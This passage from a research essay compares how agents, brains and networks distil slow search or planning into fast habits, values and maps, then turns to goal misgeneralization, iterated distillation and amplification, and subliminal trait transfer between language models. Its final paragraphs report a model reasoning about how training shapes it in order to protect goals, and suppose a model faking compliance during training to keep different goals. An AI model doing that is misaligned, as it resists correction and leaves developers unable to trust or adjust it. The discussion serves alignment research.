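V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

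In the example, the map's row for state 1 contains a 1 for states 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the others, so V(1) is 10. After the rewards change, the agent has to update only R(5) and R(6). The same row then gives V(1) = 1, and the row for state 2 gives V(2) = 10. After the transitions change, walks from states 3 and 4 correct their rows, but the row for state 1 still predicts a visit to state 5.

| Store | Values of states 1 and 2 after the rewards change | After the transitions change | Tests passed |
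|---|---|---|---|
| Action tendency | None stored; still starts at 1 | None stored; still starts at 1 | Neither |
| Cached values | 10 and 1 | 10 and 1 | Neither |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 10 and 1 | Rewards only |
| Full model | 1 and 10 | 1 and 10 | Both |

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, found the same pattern in simulated mazes. An agent with a successor representation first explored at random. The researchers then repeatedly placed it at a spot that now had a reward. When they returned it to the start, its values immediately favoured the shortest route to the reward. In another test, they placed the agent next to a new barrier so it could learn that the way was closed, but it still favoured the blocked route when they returned it to the start.

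The agent can learn the map by a rule much like Q-learning. After moving from s to s′, it updates the entry for every state j in the row for s:

M(s,j) ← M(s,j) + α[I(s,j) + γM(s′,j) − M(s,j)]

I(s,j) is 1 if j is the state the agent has just left and 0 otherwise. It replaces the reward in Q-learning, so the term in brackets is the error in predicting visits. If all entries start at 0 and α is 1, the first walk from state 1 teaches the agent only that being in a state counts as a visit to it. The second walk adds the next state, and the third adds state 5 to the row for state 1. Predictions therefore spread backwards one step per walk, as values do.

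An agent with a predictive map can value a state with one sum, but the map takes more memory than cached values. For 1,000 states, the map has a million entries, compared with 1,000 cached values.

### A map of habitual routes

The entries in the map depend on the agent's usual behavior as well as on the layout of the world. Suppose state 4 also has an exit to a state 7, which used to be empty, so the agent stopped going there and M(2,7) is 0. If the experimenter places the agent in state 7 and it finds a reward of 20, this reward adds 20 × 0 = 0 to the value of state 2. The agent keeps starting at state 1 for a reward of 10, even though the transitions have not changed and it knows the rewards. Researchers call this test policy revaluation, because the agent has to change what it does at a later state before it can value the earlier one correctly.

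One remedy is to store single steps and calculate the map from them before each choice. Russek and colleagues simulated an agent that did this. It found the detour around the barrier but failed the policy test, because its stored steps still reflected its usual behaviour. Only a planner that considers the best action at every state, including actions it has not taken for a long time, passes all three tests without further experience.

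The dependence on past behaviour may explain an old finding about rats that explore a maze before it contains any food. In one experiment, each daily visit ended for some rats when they reached the place where food would later appear, and for others after a similar time, wherever they were. Both groups later found the food more efficiently than rats that had not explored, but the first group did best. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) reproduced this advantage with a network that learned a successor representation. Each kind of exploration produced a different map, and the map was most useful when exploration had led towards the future reward.

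### How replay repairs each store

Replay can correct cached values after either change. In the example, the agent remembers that state 1 leads to state 3, which is still true. If it replays this step with α = 1, V(1) becomes 0 + V(3) = 1. Replaying the step from state 2 to state 4 raises V(2) to 10. These two steps are enough because the agent has already learned the new values of states 3 and 4.

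The map needs no replay when rewards change. When transitions change, replaying the step from 1 to 3 copies the corrected row for state 3 into the row for state 1, which now predicts visits to states 1, 3 and 6. If the agent then replays an outdated memory of the step from 3 to 5, the error returns to the row for state 3 and can spread to the row for state 1. To reduce this problem, Russek and colleagues made their simulated agent replay recent experiences more often.

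To pass the policy test as well, their agent, SR-Dyna, keeps a separate row of predictions for each action in each state. When it replays a step, it assumes it will next take the action that now looks best, whatever it did at the time. In the example, replaying the step from state 2 to state 4 would change the predicted visit from state 6 to state 7.

An action tendency is harder to repair because it contains no estimate that the agent could check. Rehearsing the decision to start at state 1 would only strengthen the tendency, so the replay has to include an evaluation from another source. If the agent also stores values, replaying the step from state 1 to state 3 produces a prediction error of 0 + 1 − 10 = −9, which can weaken the tendency. Alternatively, a search can re-examine the remembered situation and supply a new action to imitate, as in MuZero Unplugged.

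The amount of replay therefore affects SR-Dyna and ordinary Dyna-Q differently. SR-Dyna solved the reward, barrier and policy tasks after replaying 10,000 random steps, and Dyna-Q also solved all three with enough replay. With too little replay, Dyna-Q failed all three, while SR-Dyna could still adapt to new rewards. Russek and colleagues suggest using short rests or distracting tasks to test which method people use.

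The game in which Gershman, Markman and Otto gave people three minutes of rest already offers some evidence. People who counted tones and had no rest still moved towards the image that led to the larger rewards. A stored map could explain this without replay, but a fixed map cannot explain why people who rested moved further. In the thieves' game of Momennejad and colleagues, only the amounts of money changed, so some participants may have switched by using a map they already had. But replay was linked to switching, which suggests that a fixed map was not the whole explanation.

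The hippocampus could hold such a map, and it would then learn from its own replay. Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) modelled the connections between its CA3 and CA1 regions in *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*. In their model, synapses change according to the order in which neurons fire within milliseconds of each other, and the researchers proved that this rule learns the successor representation. While the simulated animal runs, predictions spread backwards from one place to the next. During fast replay, the cells for a whole path fire close together, so the model can learn about distant places directly. It can also find shortcuts that the animal has never taken.

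Learning in this model does not require dopamine. Russek and colleagues also gave dopamine a role only in learning rewards. But Costa and colleagues found that dopamine tracks errors in predicting neutral cues, which suggests that it may help train maps too. In a later test of the same rats, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, reflected value that the rats had inferred.

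### People adapt better to new rewards than to new transitions

In 2017 Momennejad and others tested people on games with the same structure as the two-path example. In the first experiment, 58 people watched sequences of pictures and learned which of two starting pictures led to more reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the transitions and showed people only the middle and last pictures before asking them to rate the starting pictures again.

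People changed their preference more when the rewards had changed than when the transitions had. Neither cached values nor a full model would produce this difference if people learned both kinds of change equally well. But people also adapted partly to new transitions, which a successor representation alone would not allow. The researchers concluded that people combine a successor representation with planning or replay. People took longer to answer after the transitions had changed, perhaps because they had to plan.

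In a second experiment, 88 people made their own choices while moving through the rooms of a castle. The odds that they switched their first move were about 2.2 times as high after a change in rewards as after a change in transitions. The experiment included a policy test, which put a large new reward in a room that people previously had little reason to enter. They did about as badly on this test as on the transition test. The policy test changes only the rewards, so difficulty in learning about new transitions can't explain their poor performance on it.

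In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the experiment with 520 people who drank alcohol, half of whom were at high risk of harm from their drinking. Participants learned the best of four routes through an environment with ten states, experienced a change in its later stages, and then chose again from the start without feedback. The environment was either a virtual apartment containing hidden cash or a virtual bar containing the participant's favourite drink.

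The 130 low-risk drinkers who played in the apartment again adapted much better to new rewards than to new transitions. They switched routes after a change in transitions no more often than in a control condition where they had no reason to switch. Unlike the 2017 participants, they did as well on the policy test as on the ordinary reward test.

This difference reopens the possibility that people plan with a full model but learn about rewards faster than about transitions. Musial and colleagues think it more likely that participants built a map of all four routes when they had to try each one at the start of a game, and then kept that map instead of letting it reflect the route they preferred. A simplified map like this fitted participants' choices somewhat better than a planner with separate learning rates, and adding a model-free influence improved the fit further. Participants also responded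 faster after transition changes (529 milliseconds on average) than after reward changes (576 milliseconds), although planning around a changed route should take time. The researchers proposed this kind of map only after seeing the results, and acknowledge that the data cannot settle the question.

High-risk drinkers did not rely on the map more than low-risk drinkers did. In the bar, both groups seemed to rely less on the map and more on model-free control.

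If people and animals use such maps, the devaluation test misses one kind of inflexibility. Making food unwelcome changes a reward, so an animal with a successor representation would press the lever less and appear to be planning. It would be inflexible only if a change some steps after the press altered where pressing led. Russek and colleagues propose that the dorsomedial striatum learns values from such a map, while the dorsolateral striatum learns them from the current state alone. The same dopamine signal could train both regions. Their proposal would explain why rats with dorsomedial damage become insensitive to devaluation, without requiring the healthy region to perform a search.

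### Habits without values

An agent can also form a habit without storing any value. In a chapter on goal-directed behaviour, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that in many theories, both older and newer, habits form through repetition, whether or not a reward follows. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* explains that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed two principles more than a century ago. Under his law of effect, animals repeat actions that led to reward. Under his less famous law of exercise, people tend to repeat what they have done before. In 2019 Miller and two co-authors developed the law of exercise into a computational theory of habits without values.

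A simple rule for such a habit is

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[x − H(s,a)]

H(s,a) is the strength of the habit of taking action a in state s, and x is 1 if the agent has just taken that action there and 0 if it took another. The bracket is an action prediction error, the difference between what the agent did and how strongly the habit predicted it. The rule has no reward term, so if H starts at 0 and α is 0.1, choosing the same path ten times raises its habit strength to 0.65, and 30 times raises it to 0.96, whether the reward is 10 or 0. If something other than the habit then makes the agent choose the other path, the old habit loses half its strength after about seven such choices.

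The subtraction is nearly the same as the one used to train AlphaGo Zero's network on visit shares, but here the target is the action the agent has just taken. That action may come from planning, cached values or following instructions, and the habit forms equally well in each case. Repeated planning can therefore produce a habit that stores the chosen action without the reasons for it.

The dopamine signal that Greenstreet and colleagues recorded in the rearmost part of the mouse striatum behaved like this error. It shrank as the mice learned which way to go after each sound, and it was also smaller when a mouse repeated its previous response to the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced more dopamine again. After a larger dopamine response, the path of the mouse's next movement was more similar to that of the previous one.

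Mice that had lost the dopamine neurons supplying this region learned more slowly than intact mice and never performed as well. These neurons may do more than train habits, since dopamine there also responds to threats such as a puff of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw both kinds of response in the same mice and suggest that separate groups of neurons may carry them.

The simulation also suggests how control could move to the value-free store without a separate process to trigger the transfer. The reward-driven learner had two parts, one that chose actions and one that predicted reward. Its action tendencies faded once the rewards were no longer surprising, while the value-free tendencies remained. The trained agent therefore still predicted how much reward it would get, but chose its actions from a store that did not contain those predictions. Value-free associations can be very stable.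 In the corresponding region of the monkey brain, learned responses last more than 100 days without reward.

Repetition also seems to matter in people. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) separately varied how often participants made a response and how much it was worth. Responses that people had chosen more often in training became stronger habits in the later test, and this effect was largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit. Some human habits, including those that began with deliberate choices, may therefore not be stored as cached values.

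### The nine cases compared

Several systems trained from slow search store more than one kind of information. AlphaZero's network, for example, stores both move probabilities and position values. If the rules of chess changed, AlphaZero's search could apply the new rules immediately, but the network's probabilities and values would still reflect the old game.

The last column of the table lists the changes each student can handle. Many of the entries are inferences from what the student seems to store, because few experiments have tested this directly.

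| Case | Teacher | Training signal | What the student stores | What it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game networks trained by tree search | Search guided by the network | Visit shares and game results | Policy and values | New positions, but not new rules or goals without retraining |
| Chess networks without search | Stockfish, or an earlier network's search | Estimated chances of winning, or visit shares | Action values or a policy, with some internal look-ahead | New positions, but less reliably if they need long calculation |
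| Language models trained on reasoning | Their own successful attempts, a larger model, or a copy with more information | Text to imitate, token probabilities or rewards | Tendencies to write certain reasoning or answers | New questions, especially if the model still reasons in writing |
| Dyna | A learned model | Prediction errors on simulated steps | Action values | New rewards and transitions, after enough simulation |
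| Hippocampus and neocortex | Remembered episodes | Errors in predicting parts of an experience | General knowledge that a planner can use | New goals; conflicting facts need slow, interleaved learning |
| Rodent replay | Probably replayed experience | Possibly reward prediction errors | Uncertain: values, a map or both | New rewards, if replay updates the right store |
| Human revaluation during rest | Probably a model or remembered episodes | Possibly simulated outcomes | Uncertain: a preference, a map or both | New rewards better than new transitions |
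| Striatum and cortex | Either one, depending on the task | The teacher's activity or chosen action | Mostly action tendencies | Loss of the teacher, but not a quick reversal of rewards |
| Habit learning in amnesia | None apart from the environment | Reward or feedback after each choice | Action tendencies or cached values | Loss of conscious memory, but not always a new format |

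## Where an agent's goals reside after distillation

A student trained by a slow process may acquire the choices that process made but not the purpose behind them. To tell whether this has happened, one has to know where to look for the goal. It can be in four places:

- The reward or scoring rule used in training. This is usually outside the agent, for example in the code that decides who has won a game.
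- The value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state.
- The action tendencies, which favour actions that earned reward or that a teacher recommended.
- An explicit aim that guides a search when the agent has to choose, such as winning this game or reaching a particular shop.

In familiar situations all four tend to lead to the same action, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which of them is in control. They can lead to different actions when the reward changes or the situation is new.

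### A new scoring rule for AlphaZero

The table shows what would happen in AlphaZero, before any retraining, if the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player won but the pieces moved as before. The entries are inferences from the program's design, not measurements.

| Place | In AlphaZero | Just after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Code that scores finished games | Rewards being checkmated |
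| Value function | The network's value for a position | Still high where the old rule favoured the player |
| Action tendencies | The network's move probabilities | Still favour checkmating the opponent |
| Explicit aim | What the tree search maximises | New scores for finished games, old values for the rest |

For example, White might be able to checkmate at once or play a quiet move that keeps a large advantage. The network gives the mating move a probability of 0.9 and the quiet move 0.1, and it values the position after the quiet move at 0.9 for White. Without search, the program would checkmate and lose. The search scores the checkmate as −1. If the quiet move's average value stayed at 0.9, the PUCT rule with c = 1 would send only four of 100 simulations to the mating move. The program would avoid losing immediately, but by choosing a position that the network rates highly because White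 is close to checkmate.

Training on these visit shares would soon teach the policy not to checkmate. Play in the middle game would take longer to change, because searches there rarely reach the end of a game and so depend on the old values. New results would gradually correct those values, probably starting with positions near the end. Reversing the sign of every value would not reliably correct them faster, because both players would now choose different moves. A chess network that plays without search would need retraining from the start, because it has no explicit aim that a programmer could change, unless its internal look-ahead contains one.

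A value function can also be wrong when the rules have not changed. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, imagines a Go program whose search steers skilfully towards positions that a faulty value network rates highly. Such a program is very capable, but it isn't aimed at winning. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that if an agent's estimate of reward is biased, better knowledge of what its actions lead to can make this problem worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

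Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found different goals in three of the four places at once. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The agent had a policy and a value function but no search. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

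The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but its value function was high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The value function was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent's policy kept it running right, through the wall, in all 114 cases.

### How a student can match its teacher and pursue something else

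Researchers call the CoinRun result goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. The argument that a distilled student could do the same has five premises:

1. Training compares the student with its teacher only in situations that come up during training.
2. In those situations, at least two different goals favour the same actions.
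3. A student with either goal therefore matches the teacher equally well, so the comparison cannot favour the intended one. Which goal the student acquires depends on what its network learns most easily, on its random starting parameters and on its earlier training.
4. The student's skills carry over to new situations.
5. In some of those situations, the two goals favour different actions.

If all five hold, a student can copy its teacher perfectly in training and later competently pursue a different goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this result for training that leaves the goal ambiguous. The argument shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

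Designers have the most control over the second premise. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Distilling a teacher's probabilities for all the moves, rather than just its chosen moves, also rules out more alternative goals, though only in the situations that training covers.

But the goals do not have to agree perfectly for the failure to occur. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept prioritizing shields over apples. It had eaten some apples in training, so it had information that could distinguish the two goals. Agents trained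 on episodes of 100 steps encountered more situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

Another of their experiments is closer to distillation, because the agent could learn from a partner. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from one episode to the next. In training, it earned reward for the correct order and could follow an expert partner who knew it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this partner skilfully around the obstacles, even though it could observe its reward becoming more and more negative. It had learned to imitate its partner, which in training worked as well as finding the right order.

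Shah and colleagues say that an agent has a goal if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that goal, whether or not the network represents it internally. By this definition, the agents in the experiments can have the goal of getting shields or of following without an inner desire to do either.

Newer tests show the same pattern. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), trained policies competently pursued a substitute goal that had never been the training reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined how such goals depend on training history. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

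The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young scored each object using an agent's choices in some of the pairs, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents also kept some preference for the features of their earlier goal after training on the later one. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more attractive and the agent learned less about the new feature. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

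None of these agents learned from the results of a search. The experiments support the premises, but they do not measure how often distillation changes a goal. They also suggest that a student with several teachers may keep goals from the earlier ones.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), depends on students keeping their teachers' aims. The proposal is for tasks that are hard to score, such as being a good personal assistant, and has four steps:

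1. A network learns to imitate a person doing the task.
2. The person does the task with the help of many copies of the network. One copy might look for a meeting time while another checks the budget. This is amplification.
3. A new network learns to reproduce the decisions that the person and the copies make together. This is distillation.
4. The person repeats the second and third steps with copies of the new network.

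AlphaGo Zero trains in much the same way, with tree search as the amplification step. The rules of Go determine the winner, whereas IDA relies on a person's judgement. Christiano did not recommend using tree search to pursue simple goals in the real world, because it would not keep the system's aims in line with what people want. He hoped that a system that already had roughly the right aims could keep them while thinking for longer.

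Critics object that ordinary training on a teacher's decisions doesn't guarantee that the student inherits the aims behind them. The five premises could apply in every round. If each round had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a lasting change of aim, the chance of at least one such change in 20 rounds would be 33 per cent.

One reply is to train the student only to imitate the amplified system, instead of rewarding it for decisions the system approves of. A student that imitates has less opportunity to discover harmful ways of earning approval. But imitation does not remove the ambiguity in the third premise.

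Christiano has also suggested training the student on inputs designed to make it fail, checking its behaviour formally, and making its internal workings easier to understand. He considered all three very difficult but saw no decisive obstacle. Critics doubt that a student trained under such restrictions could compete with one trained without them.

AlexMennen replies that distillation does not have to preserve aims perfectly, as long as the next round of amplification corrects the errors. In AlphaGo Zero, the network only approximates the search, so distillation makes it somewhat worse at pursuing victory, but the next search and new game results more than make up for this. The reply works well for Go, where a lost game exposes a mistaken value estimate. In IDA, a person has to notice the change of aim, and the copies of the model helping that person may share the changed aim.

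### Traits that are not visible in the training data

A person who checks the teacher's output may also overlook something that the student learns from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

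1. A language model receives an instruction to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A copy of the original language model trains on the remaining replies, without the instruction.
4. The researchers ask this student about its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names cats much more often than before.

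A very simple network shows how this could happen. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on w₁ + w₂, its preference for cats depends on w₁ alone, and both parameters start at 0. Giving the teacher a preference for cats raises its w₁, and therefore the sum, to 1. The student also starts with both parameters at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's sum. Gradient descent raises both parameters equally, to 0.5, which gives the student half the teacher's preference. If the student's preference depended on a third parameter instead, it would learn the numbers without the preference.

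Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher if both started with the same parameters, whatever the output is about. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof covers only one training step. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that, over the course of training, the student learns to add a particular pattern to its internal activity, and that this pattern reproduces the teacher's bias.

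Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They used LoRA, which freezes a network's parameters and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when this addition was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained the whole network. Transfer also depended on the instructions in the student's prompt. One student originally mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent when the prompt began with the standard instruction used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without that instruction.

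In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) obtained transfer even when they trained the whole network, though they used a much smaller language model. Transfer also occurred when teacher and student started with different parameters, but it was much weaker. The table gives some of their results for the Pythia family of language models. The last column covers only students whose preference exceeded that of every comparison student.

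| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median increase in preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same language model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The trait leaves traces in the numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in another model family. A student can learn from a cat-loving teacher's slightly more frequent use of certain numbers, even though a reader would be unlikely to notice it.

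The student can also write the text itself and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each token, much as in Shenfeld and colleagues' method. Tang and colleagues found that this transferred preferences more consistently and with less training. When they excluded animal names from the comparison between teacher and student, transfer fell sharply but did not disappear. Training on the teacher's full probabilities can therefore also transfer more of what nobody intended to teach.

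It is less clear whether the student acquires a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of preferences have used teachers that like something, such as owls. Their students may have learned to like owls, or just to mention them more often. Tang and colleagues did find much stronger transfer when they asked about preferences than in unrelated contexts. A teacher that disliked owls would be a better test, because a student that inherited its preference should avoid them.

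For IDA, subliminal learning could be an advantage as well as a danger. If each student starts from the same network as its teacher, copying may preserve the teacher's aims, good or bad, even where the examples do not fully specify them. Reading the examples would not reveal whether those aims are good or bad.

### Habits that choose goals

People can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) tested this idea. Kool and colleagues illustrate it with a journalist who reports on different events every day. Getting interviews was valuable yesterday, so the journalist can adopt that goal again today without comparing it with every other possible goal. The journalist still has to plan how to get each interview, because interviewing a president requires a different plan from interviewing a dissident.

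To test for habitual goals, Cushman and Morris modified the spaceship game. In one version, participants chose between two of four actions. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and actions 2 and 4 to a red one. Occasionally, any of the four led to a green state instead. Suppose someone chose action 1, unexpectedly reached the green state and won money. A planner should not become keener on blue, because every action is equally likely to lead to green. A habit of choosing action 1 might become stronger, but that would not affect action 3.

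If the person nevertheless becomes more likely to choose action 3, the reward must have strengthened the goal that the two actions share, reaching blue. Cushman and Morris found evidence for this kind of learning. In such cases, a cached value selects the explicit goal of a later search, so someone can plan flexibly for a goal they hold out of habit. An experimenter who looked only at how the person pursued the goal would miss the inflexibility that the devaluation test is meant to detect.

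### From habit back to reasoning

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that habits can also supply reasoning with new beliefs and aims. People rationalize when, after acting, they construct the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and they often adopt those beliefs and desires. Cushman proposes that this transfers useful information from habits, instincts and social norms to reasoning, in the opposite direction to distillation from search.

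A tennis player may have a habit of rushing to the net after serving. If asked why, she might say she wanted to attack while her opponent was off balance. This may not have been her reason at the time, but if she adopts it as an aim, she can use it to plan in other situations. The habit may still contain information that her reasoning lacks, because it reflects the results of many past points. A planner has to estimate the result by imagining what comes next. A habit can also outlast any memory of the experiences that formed it.

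People change their preferences to fit their actions. In one experiment, researchers tricked participants into believing they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations. Those who thought they had chosen Greece began to like it more. This supports Cushman's account of what people do, but not the claim that changing preferences this way is useful, because a choice that never happened contains no information about Greece.

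The transfer can also copy mistakes. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood. Most of these are toxic, but some are harmless relatives. A woman who concluded from her own avoidance that all of them were dangerous would be wrong about the harmless ones. Critics have questioned whether Cushman identifies any habits suitable for rationalization. Others think the main benefit of rationalization is to make people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with.

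### Training on reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude language models. According to the announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the document explains why Claude should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. It keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. A model trained on such explanations might store only the recommended conduct, learn to state the reasons without using them, or use the reasons to decide what to do.

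Earlier experiments suggest that the reasons may not guide the conduct. In STaR, some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. When Molfetta and colleagues trained a language model to copy explanations of good moves, it began to make illegal moves. The forum post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes between knowing what an action would lead to and letting that knowledge affect the choice. It cites recent incidents as some evidence that a language model can have the knowledge and not act on it.

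An experiment could separate these possibilities by changing the facts that a reason depends on, much as devaluation changes the value of an outcome. Suppose an assistant learns not to read out a customer's address because a stranger might overhear. In one test, the customer asks for their address while alone on a private line, so the reason no longer applies. In another, the customer is in a crowded shop and asks for their bank balance, which the training never mentioned. An assistant that stored only the behavior would withhold the address and read out the balance, whereas one that used the reason would read out the address and withhold the balance.

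The assistant could pass both tests because it learned about privacy from other text. Training a second assistant on the same conduct without the reasons would show how much the reasons had added. The result might also depend on whether the assistant can write out its reasoning before it answers. Written reasoning can include the reason as an explicit aim, while an immediate answer has to come from what the network has stored. But a written reason may also just rationalize a choice that the network's action tendencies had already determined.

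A language model that considers its own training would be harder to test. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about which behaviour training will reinforce. It seemed to be protecting goals that it took to be its developers'. A language model with other goals could use the same reasoning to preserve them by behaving as its teacher wanted during training. It would then match its teacher because of a goal that differs, whereas the student in the five-premise argument does so because their goals happen to agree in training.

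Researchers are beginning to measure how training selects such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. These pressures could also matter for later models. Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways, but Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's language models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones.
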